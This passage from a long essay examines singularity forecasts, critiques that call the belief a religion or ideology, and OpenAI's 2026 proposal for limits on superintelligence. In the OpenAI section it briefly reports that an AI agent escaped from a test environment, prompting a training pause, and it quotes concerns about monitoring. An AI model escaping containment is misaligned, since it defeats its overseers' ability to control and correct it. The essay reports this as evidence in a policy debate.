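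Von Foerster's 1960 article ended by discussing how society might limit births, and included a calculation that a stable population would require roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed the date. According to Cohen, he chose the exact day as a joke because it was his birthday. The article gave a margin of five and a half years either way, but the formula was still wrong, since by 2020 the population was less than a third of what it predicted.

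A curve that had fitted almost 2,000 years of data failed because greater prosperity stopped leading to more children. Advocates of a singularity can reply that AI would restore the feedback, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how strong the new feedback is, which can't be established from a good fit to past data.

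### Early dates for thinking machines

Two forecasts from 1965 turned out to be wrong. I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Vernor Vinge's forecast has not failed yet. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. AI now surpasses people at some intellectual work, but the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and the general superhuman intelligence Vinge had in mind does not exist. His forecast is also easier to meet than one that names a single year, because it spans 25 years.

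Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a more precise forecast. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a review of his own predictions from the start of 2010, he put the most likely year for roughly human-level AI at 2025 and his average estimate at 2028. His forecast may have been slightly early, depending on what counts as human-level, but it was far closer than Good's or Herbert Simon's.

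### Scoring Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil deserves some credit for publishing hundreds of predictions with dates. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results. He later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

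| Predictions for | Who marked them | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct partly because people carried small devices in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. Some critics marked down his prediction of telephones that translate speech, but he fairly objects that several such apps were on sale by December 2009.

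The percentages are a crude measure, because some predictions were much easier than others and many were bound to succeed or fail together. For example, the volunteers unanimously rejected five statements about 2019, all concerning realistic virtual contact with people or places. There is also no good baseline, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to judge the same statements. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

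Kurzweil's record is best in computing and AI. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also foresaw a worldwide network giving people access to most human knowledge. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats, but Kurzweil's bet on the test requires much longer interviews.

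Even in computing, Kurzweil often expected advances too soon. He predicted that in 2019, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate of the brain's capacity. A graphics card at about that price performed less than a hundredth as many.

Ray Kurzweil's solar forecast was right about falling costs but wrong about how much energy solar would supply. In 2011 he told Grist that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy and was doubling every two years. At that rate, it would have met about 90% of 2011's energy demand by 2026. Solar output grew about 33-fold between 2011 and 2024, doubling about every 2.6 years, but his starting figure was several times too high. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and only about 2% of all the energy people used.

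Kurzweil's forecasts have been least accurate on materials and the human body. He expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. He also expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by then, but it was about 73 worldwide and 84 in Japan. The general-purpose molecular factories he expected in the 2020s do not exist. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* commented in 2020 that his forecasts for software had been much better than those for hardware and biology. An end to scarcity would require success in the fields where his forecasts have been least accurate.

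### Always twenty years away?

Critics often say that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) with a database of 257 predictions published since 1950. They could reduce the timelines in 95 of these to a single date for human-level AI, usually by taking the middle of a range.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. Fifteen predictions had already failed, mostly those from before the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in AI collapsed. Armstrong and Sotala found that the time horizons of the failed predictions followed much the same pattern as those of the rest.

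They found no support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted AI no better than amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it marked predictions made by experts, but it marked predictions that relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field.

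| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, forecasters still preferred dates about 20 years ahead, but the differences between groups are large. One reason may be that optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, thinks this could plausibly bias predictions towards early dates, as could the greater chance that optimistic predictions are published. It still thinks AI predictions could be fairly informative.

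A repeated forecast of "20 years from now" can be wrong for decades and then come true. The forecast was clearly wrong in 1970, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which many well-informed people now consider realistic.

### What sceptics said AI could not do

Sceptics have also made testable forecasts. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. The computer Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

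Progress in AI has undercut recent sceptical forecasts more quickly than earlier ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The economist Bryan Caplan had built a forecasting record that the programmer Dan Luu rated 100% accurate, largely by betting against other people's bad predictions. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would earn As on five out of six such exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam two months later.

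People remember these cases because the sceptics lost, so they cannot show how often sceptics are wrong. Forecasts collected in advance are a better test. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

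Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs unpredictable insights, and said its age suggested that a solution was not close. They were right, as it remained open for another 14 years. They also discussed the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that human-like AI is impossible because any consistent formal system contains a true statement that it cannot prove. AI's recent proofs show that this limit has not kept machines from doing advanced mathematics, though they do not refute Lucas's claim about minds.

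Sceptics have also been right, sometimes for decades. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early AI programs would not progress from puzzles to ordinary human abilities, because people rely on intuition and context that programmers cannot write down as rules. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes this criticism among its five case studies. Dreyfus's criticism was a much better guide to the next few decades than Herbert Simon's forecast. Researchers eventually got past the obstacle he had identified, largely by training neural networks on examples instead of writing rules.

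Forecasts about driverless cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic. Driverless taxis now do this every day. But in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and Tesla's first small public service opened only in June 2025. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that driverless cars would spread slowly. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his annual review of predictions he had made a year earlier, with dates running to 2050, and few people on either side of the argument have been as willing to check their own forecasts.

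### What forecasters expect now

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15% replied, or 2,778 people. Some of them read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. A little over half of those who read it gave it at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. The response rate was low, so the people who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

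The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two events are nearly the same.

The same researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. That judgment may also look worse now. Both surveys predate the events of 2026.

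The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, Patel changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, and wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil said in a debate that there was about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's more cautious median date for full automation, 2040, is still five years earlier than the date Kurzweil gives for the singularity.

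### What a missed date proves

A missed date is evidence, though often weak, against the claim behind the forecast. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave superintelligence a 50% chance of ever arriving, and thought that if it did, any year in the next century was equally likely. After 61 years without it, that person should have lowered the chance to about 28%, and someone who started at 90% should have lowered it to about 78%. These figures are based only on the time that has passed without superintelligence, and the recent progress of AI is a reason to raise them.

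Why a forecast failed matters more than how many years it was off. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. They underestimated the work but were right that a machine could do it. Von Foerster's formula failed because the feedback behind it stopped, so waiting longer will not make it come true. The forecast of an intelligence explosion would fail in the same way if the difficulty of AI research grew faster than AI's ability to do it. Past missed dates can't show whether that will happen.

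## Is the singularity a religion or an ideology, and would that refute it?

When people keep believing a forecast after many of its dates have passed, critics look for reasons other than evidence. Some critics of the singularity call it a religion in technical language, which people believe because it gives them hope. Others call it an ideology, which companies and investors spread because it brings them money and power. The first charge uses "myth" in Mircea Eliade's sense and the second in Roland Barthes's. A myth in either sense may still be true, so both groups need a further argument to dismiss the forecast.

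### A second Eden

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that people in the West have hoped for salvation through technology for about a thousand years. Early Christian writers mostly thought that crafts had nothing to do with salvation. In the ninth century, the theologian John Scotus Eriugena instead described crafts as part of the likeness to God that people had before the Fall of Adam and Eve. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the Fall had cost people both their innocence and their command over nature. He thought religion could partly restore their innocence, and the arts and sciences could partly restore their command over nature. Noble found the same hope among twentieth-century engineers who worked on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

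In Genesis, God punishes Adam by making him work the ground for his food. Machines that ended work and scarcity would undo that punishment, so Noble's history fits the promise of abundance at least as well as the promise of superintelligence.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, concluded that popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, ancient texts that reveal how God will end the present world. Geraci and Robinson name 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and Revelation among the models. According to Mareš, Geraci found four shared motifs: a universe divided into two opposed parts, a feeling of being out of place in the present world, a better world to come and the wish to live for ever. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the opposed parts are the weak body and the mind, which people will free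 by copying it into a computer. The ancient texts also promise plenty. In 2 Baruch, every vine will have a thousand branches, each with a thousand clusters of a thousand grapes, and each grape will yield more than 200 litres of wine.

Mareš's own version of the pattern has four stages. The first is a prophecy of the singularity. The second is an identity crisis, because people lose their special place as the most intelligent beings. In the third, humanity is at a threshold between what it was and what it will be. The last is salvation, in the form of a life beyond the limits of the body.

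The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), preferred to compare the singularity to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements. Gnostics taught that a lesser god had botched the material world and that secret knowledge could free the spirit from it. Ganascia saw a similar contempt for the body in plans to upload minds. He also objected that believers move too easily from what is possible to what is probable. Nobody has shown that a self-improving machine is impossible, but that alone is no reason to expect one.

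These likenesses are real, but such a general pattern also fits forecasts that partly came true. In 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that people who could release the energy inside atoms might turn the world into "one smiling Garden of Eden". H. G. Wells used Soddy's ideas in a novel about atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and a year later he worked out how a chain reaction could release the energy. By 1945 the prophecy about atomic energy had come true, but the salvation did not follow. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear plants now supply about 9% of the world's electricity at ordinary prices. Anyone who dismissed atomic energy in 1909 because Soddy sounded like a preacher would have rejected a correct prediction about physics along with a mistaken one about paradise.

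### Is belief in the singularity an act of faith?

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) turns the charge that belief in the singularity is religious into a precise argument. Fideism is the view that people should believe something despite having little or no evidence for it. The chapter compares the singularity with Christian miracles such as the Resurrection, because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. It recognises three ways to believe in such an event. An empiricist relies on direct perception, a rationalist relies on a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, and a fideist believes without either.

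1. Belief in the singularity must be empiricist, rationalist or fideist.
2. Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so the belief is not empiricist.
3. The main argument for the singularity is Chalmers's version of Good's, with its three premises about human-level AI, AI above human level and superintelligence.
4. That argument is valid, but its premises are not all probable, so the belief is not rationalist.
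5. The belief is therefore fideist.

The fourth step needs the most support. Bringsjord and his co-authors judge the premises on the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's scale, which rises from "counterbalanced" (as likely as not) through "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident" to "certain". They say human-level AI is not certain, because it is logically possible that human minds compute things no ordinary computer can. Nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, so human-level AI is not beyond reasonable doubt either. It is not evident either, because in 2012 a bright toddler could hold a better conversation than any machine.

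They deny that it is even probable, because more than 2,000 years after Aristotle began the formal study of reasoning, computers still could not program as well as a mediocre beginner. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They also argue that believers cannot know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive unless they can explain what the extra intelligence would consist of. Better chess would not count, because a known method would play perfect chess on a fast enough computer.

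The evidence about toddlers and beginners is now out of date, because chatbots converse fluently and AI agents finish programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. Vernor Vinge, in a reply printed with the chapter, had already guessed that the computers of 2012 could do the kind of programming the chapter said they could not. He also described one form the extra intelligence could take, "weak superhumanity", in which a machine matches a human mind but runs much faster, and he expected stronger forms to exist. Another respondent, Michael Anissimov, attributed the idea that minds are more powerful than computers to a wish to see humans as special.

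The chapter also treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose each of the three premises has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. Every premise is then probable, so the believer passes the rationalist test, but the conclusion has only a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A person could reasonably accept that estimate and still prepare for the singularity. Vinge similarly recommended imagining several scenarios and watching for signs of each. The charge of faith therefore applies to people who are certain, and to those who name a year with confidence. Even in their case, the chapter states that its conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity will not come.

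### Laws of history

The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that make its course predictable. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

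Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, calls Kurzweil's version a "totalizing historicism". Kurzweil begins with Moore's law about computer chips, then extends it to all technology and back through all of biological evolution. Stephens points out that this gives Kurzweil plenty of freedom to choose which events to count. More than a century ago, the American historian Henry Adams similarly proposed a formula for the acceleration of progress, based on how much coal a society burned, and predicted a great transformation for 2025.

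Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, collected the data behind a central graph in *The Singularity Is Near* but rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he grouped 302 events from 15 timelines, some of them weak, into 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. He assumed that every milestone was equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that come closer together must therefore each bring more change, so the acceleration depends partly on this definition and on who chose the events.

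An exponential curve fits these data almost as well as an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves give very different dates for the next milestones.

| Milestone | Exponential curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential curve implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, which did not happen. The S-curve allowed no milestones before 2033, so it looks too slow if today's AI counts as one. Modis also suggested that there may be no acceleration, and that recent events may only seem more numerous because people remember them better.

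Popper's objection works well against such curves, but it does not apply to every argument for a singularity. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which describe what will follow if certain conditions hold. The economists make such predictions when they model what returns to research an intelligence explosion would require, and researchers can try to measure those returns. Popper's argument also supports Vinge, who expected prediction to fail because nobody can foresee what greater minds would discover. And it counts against the claim that the singularity will never come, since that too is a forecast about future knowledge.

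In *Singular Simplicity*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked extrapolation using the example of devices that let people send signals from their brains to a computer. The rate had risen from two bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored how hard users had to concentrate and how little anyone knew about the link between thoughts and brain activity. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts had the date wrong, but researchers got much further than a reader of Nordmann's article would expect.

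Nordmann also doubted that progress was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered less. A reader commented on the article that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, because an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve itself, regardless of how fast progress was before.

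### Who gains from the story?

Nordmann proposed an explanation for why well-informed people accept the forecast. Research that combines computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology needs specialists from many fields, who have to take one another's claims on trust. They would each challenge a wild claim about their own subject, but have little reason to challenge a partner whose optimism helps the whole team. In this way, without anyone having to lie, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

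In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called solutionism, the habit of treating complicated social problems as technical ones with neat answers. For example, the world's farmers already grow enough food for everyone, but hundreds of millions of people go hungry, mostly because of poverty and war. A machine that doubled the harvest would not by itself feed them. Mareš reports that Morozov also thinks the singularity story helps justify concentrating power in large technology companies.

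The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that seven movements with followers in Silicon Valley form a single ideology. They called it TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres traced the ideology to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

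That ancestry is a reason to examine the goals of these movements, but it does not show that their forecasts are wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists in many fields still use. The paper makes a better argument when it says that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but that it is unclear what test could show that a machine meant to do everything is safe.

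In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes an ideology of technological salvation and explains why it appeals to billionaires. It turns every problem into a technical one, makes the endless growth of their companies look like a service to humanity, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. For much of the book, Becker also compares the ideology's promises with physics and biology, and only this comparison could show that the promises are false.

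James O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predictions of superintelligence are "a strategy for power". A forecast of five to 20 years is near enough to attract huge investments but too distant for anyone to have to answer for it yet. Company leaders describe its arrival as inevitable, which hides the decisions that would bring it about. Meanwhile, lawmakers pay less attention to present problems, such as software that tracks warehouse workers' movements.

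O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days and several board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that investors' interests prevailed over talk of saving humanity as soon as the two conflicted. The episode supports that view, though it does not show what each employee believed.

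O'Sullivan also argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because money and researchers go to whatever people expect. That is a good reason to deny that superintelligence is inevitable. But if investment makes AI advance faster, the forecast becomes more likely to come true, whatever the investors' motives. O'Sullivan would probably accept this, since he is concerned with who decides what kind of AI people build, and he writes that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

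Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, combines the charges of religion and ideology. Grba finds fantasies of omnipotence and immortality in the singularity story and doubts that technology companies would give up their privileges to benefit humanity. A company could build everything it promises and still keep most of the gains, so this doubt applies even if the technical forecasts are right.

### Waiting for AI to fix the climate

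O'Sullivan accuses AI companies of using future benefits to excuse present pollution. When critics point to AI's energy use, he writes, the companies reply that advanced AI could solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, gave a well-known version of this reply at a conference in Washington in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

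A simple calculation shows when such a bet makes sense. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly the present amount, and can cut this steadily to zero over 30 years. Suppose also that in ten years AI may make it possible to cut emissions three times as fast. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C of warming.

| Policy | AI speeds up the cuts after ten years | AI does not help |
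|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 420 billion tonnes, 0.19 °C | 600 billion tonnes, 0.27 °C |
| Wait ten years, then start | 600 billion tonnes, 0.27 °C | 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.45 °C |

Cutting emissions now leads to less warming whether or not the AI helps. Even if everything goes well, waiting for AI only achieves what the world could have done without it. Hope for better technology would justify delay only if early cuts were very expensive or prevented the AI from being developed.

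Schmidt meant the second case, since he was objecting to limits on AI, not to climate policy in general. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to cause only about 1% of energy-related emissions in 2035, so exempting them would do little harm if AI helped. But the hope that AI will help doesn't justify burning coal or gas for anything else. O'Sullivan names no government that has postponed cuts because it expects AI to make them easier, so the charge is better supported as a criticism of what executives say than as an explanation of slow climate policy.

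### The debunking argument

Many of these critics describe what causes the belief and leave readers to infer that it is unreasonable. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes the inference openly, writing that excitement about human-level AI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and in full it goes like this:

1. People believe in the singularity because they hope for it or profit from it.
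2. Hope and profit would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief with such a cause is unjustified unless independent evidence supports it.
4. Belief in the singularity is therefore unjustified unless independent evidence supports it.

The conclusion is about whether the belief is justified, so the belief could still be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, then hears an AI executive predict that it will. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how likely the executive was to make the same prediction if it were false.

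| What the executive does | Chance of saying it if superintelligence is near | Chance of saying it if not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a boast that suits the company either way | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Gives an honest but hopeful forecast | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Gives a warning that costs the company money | 30% | 5% | 60% |

If a listener started out thinking a claim was 20% likely, successful debunking returns them to 20%, not to zero. Similarly, a claim's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single dense "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea because it resembled the creation story. That resemblance no longer mattered after radio astronomers reported in 1965 the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

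The first premise of the argument is also doubtful. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil quotes the writer George Gilder, who had described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil accepts the resemblance but denies that he was searching for a new faith. He began to chart trends because, as an inventor, he needed to know which components would be cheap enough by the time a product was ready, and this gave him a practical reason to be accurate. But he has also said that he wants to use AI to recreate his father, who died in 1970, and in a 2009 documentary he answered the question of whether God exists with "not yet".

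Both motives may have influenced him. His forecasts have been most accurate in computing, where he needed them for his work, and least accurate on the human body, where he had the most to hope for. But he also knew more about computers than about biology, so we can't tell from his record whether hope or ignorance led him astray. Evidence about forecasters in general counts against the first premise. Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency among them to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

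Sceptics have motives too. A professor may want human expertise to stay valuable, and a programmer may want to keep a job. If a motive were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the sceptics' doubts as well, and we would have only the evidence to judge by.

Eden also defends the singularity by separating hypotheses that scientists can examine from the "pulp" singularities of films. In *The Terminator* a malevolent AI hunts people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Most serious authors reject such plots and worry about AI that is indifferent to people. Eden complains that critics attack the films and then treat the whole debate as illegitimate. He cites an American think tank that called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for their warnings.

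Eden is right that mocking a film does not refute the singularity, but Noble, Geraci and Mareš criticize books and essays that were meant seriously. Kurzweil also presents measured trends in computing in the same book as a forecast that intelligence will spread through the universe. Readers therefore have to separate the claims within a single work, not just sort authors into scientists and storytellers.

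### Believers who warn

Many believers in the singularity expect it to be a disaster, so hope is unlikely to be the reason they believe in it. In 1996, according to Mareš, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life" and wanted people to hurry towards it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence even though he has given up that hope, so hope cannot be the only basis for the expectation.

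Mareš replies that the utopia and the catastrophe are two halves of one myth, and that each makes the other more convincing. Religions can include both. The Social Science Research Council cites a distinction between millennialism, the belief in a peaceful transition to a utopian era, and millenarianism, the belief that destruction comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, predict destruction with no utopia for people afterward. If hope and dread both count as signs of myth, almost any strong belief about the future would count, so calling the singularity a myth gives no particular reason to doubt it.

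The charge of self-interest is harder to answer when the warnings come from company leaders. Ganascia compared the technology giants to firefighters who start fires and then offer to put them out. O'Sullivan thinks that warnings make executives look like indispensable guardians and make ordinary regulation seem trivial. Self-interest of this kind does not explain the warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposal would end the leading AI companies' main business. The best test of the companies' own sincerity is whether they accept costs to their business.

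OpenAI has provided a partial test. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company that wanted to pass a threshold would first have to show that it had enough safeguards.

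Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. The scale is awkward for comparing AI with people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did. A low perplexity does not by itself show how far a model has surpassed people at anything else. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where to set it, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

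Some evidence suggests the concern is sincere. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Such a statement could put off investors and invite regulation.

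There is also evidence of self-interest. A shared limit would slow OpenAI's rivals too, and a company near the front may gain if everyone has to slow down. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Brockman has been the biggest donor to a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. The article concerned an earlier document of OpenAI policy ideas. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found that document better than its predecessors and liked some of its suggestions, such as auditing, but pointed to the lobbying.

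A proposal with no numerical limit, inspector or penalty is easy to make, so it should change a sceptic's mind only slightly. A limit that OpenAI kept while its rivals ignored it would be much stronger evidence. But the proposal does conflict with one part of O'Sullivan's account, because executives who say they might never build superintelligence are no longer describing it as inevitable.

### How much of the charge remains?

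Calling the singularity a religion or an ideology does almost nothing to refute the claim that AI progress is accelerating. The results of programming, mathematics and research tests do not depend on what the testers hope for, and METR does not sell the models it assesses. Anthropic's commercial interest is still a concern where it chose which evidence the public could see, but that is a reason to ask for the data.

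The charges of religion and ideology have more force against confident forecasts of a runaway. The evidence allows for both a runaway and self-improvement that fades, so people have to rely on judgement, which hope and money can easily influence. That is a reason to discount a firm date from a company that is raising money, and also a firm denial from someone whose profession depends on human expertise. It is not a reason to think a runaway is impossible.

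The promise to end scarcity is more vulnerable. It is the part of the story that most resembles Eden, and Soddy and Strauss were wrong when they made a similar promise about atomic energy. Some of its best-known advocates sell AI, robots or solar panels, and there is little evidence so far of the falling prices they predict. Their claims should count for little until they can point to cheaper metals, food and power. These objections do not refute the engineering, because whether a cheap method of refining ore works does not depend on the faith or financial interests of the people who predicted it.

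The charges are still mostly valid against the claim that the singularity would produce a good society, which no benchmark can test in advance. An intelligence explosion could happen as Good described it, and people would still have to decide who owns the machines, who shares in what they produce and who can switch them off. If people treat the singularity as salvation or fate, they may leave those decisions to the companies that build the machines.

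## Would a singularity bring utopia?

Even if machines could supply everyone on Earth with plenty, people would still need a way to get what the machines made, and Evgeny Morozov's example of hunger shows that they might not have one. Farmers already produce nearly 3,000 kilocalories of food per person per day, while the average person needs about 2,350. Yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025 (UN News, 2026). Africa had 309 million of them, more than any other region. Nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026).

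The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people eat what they can grow, buy or receive from others, so some can starve while the shops are full. In 1943, two to three million people died in a famine in Bengal. By Sen's harvest figures, which historians have since questioned, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer buy enough.

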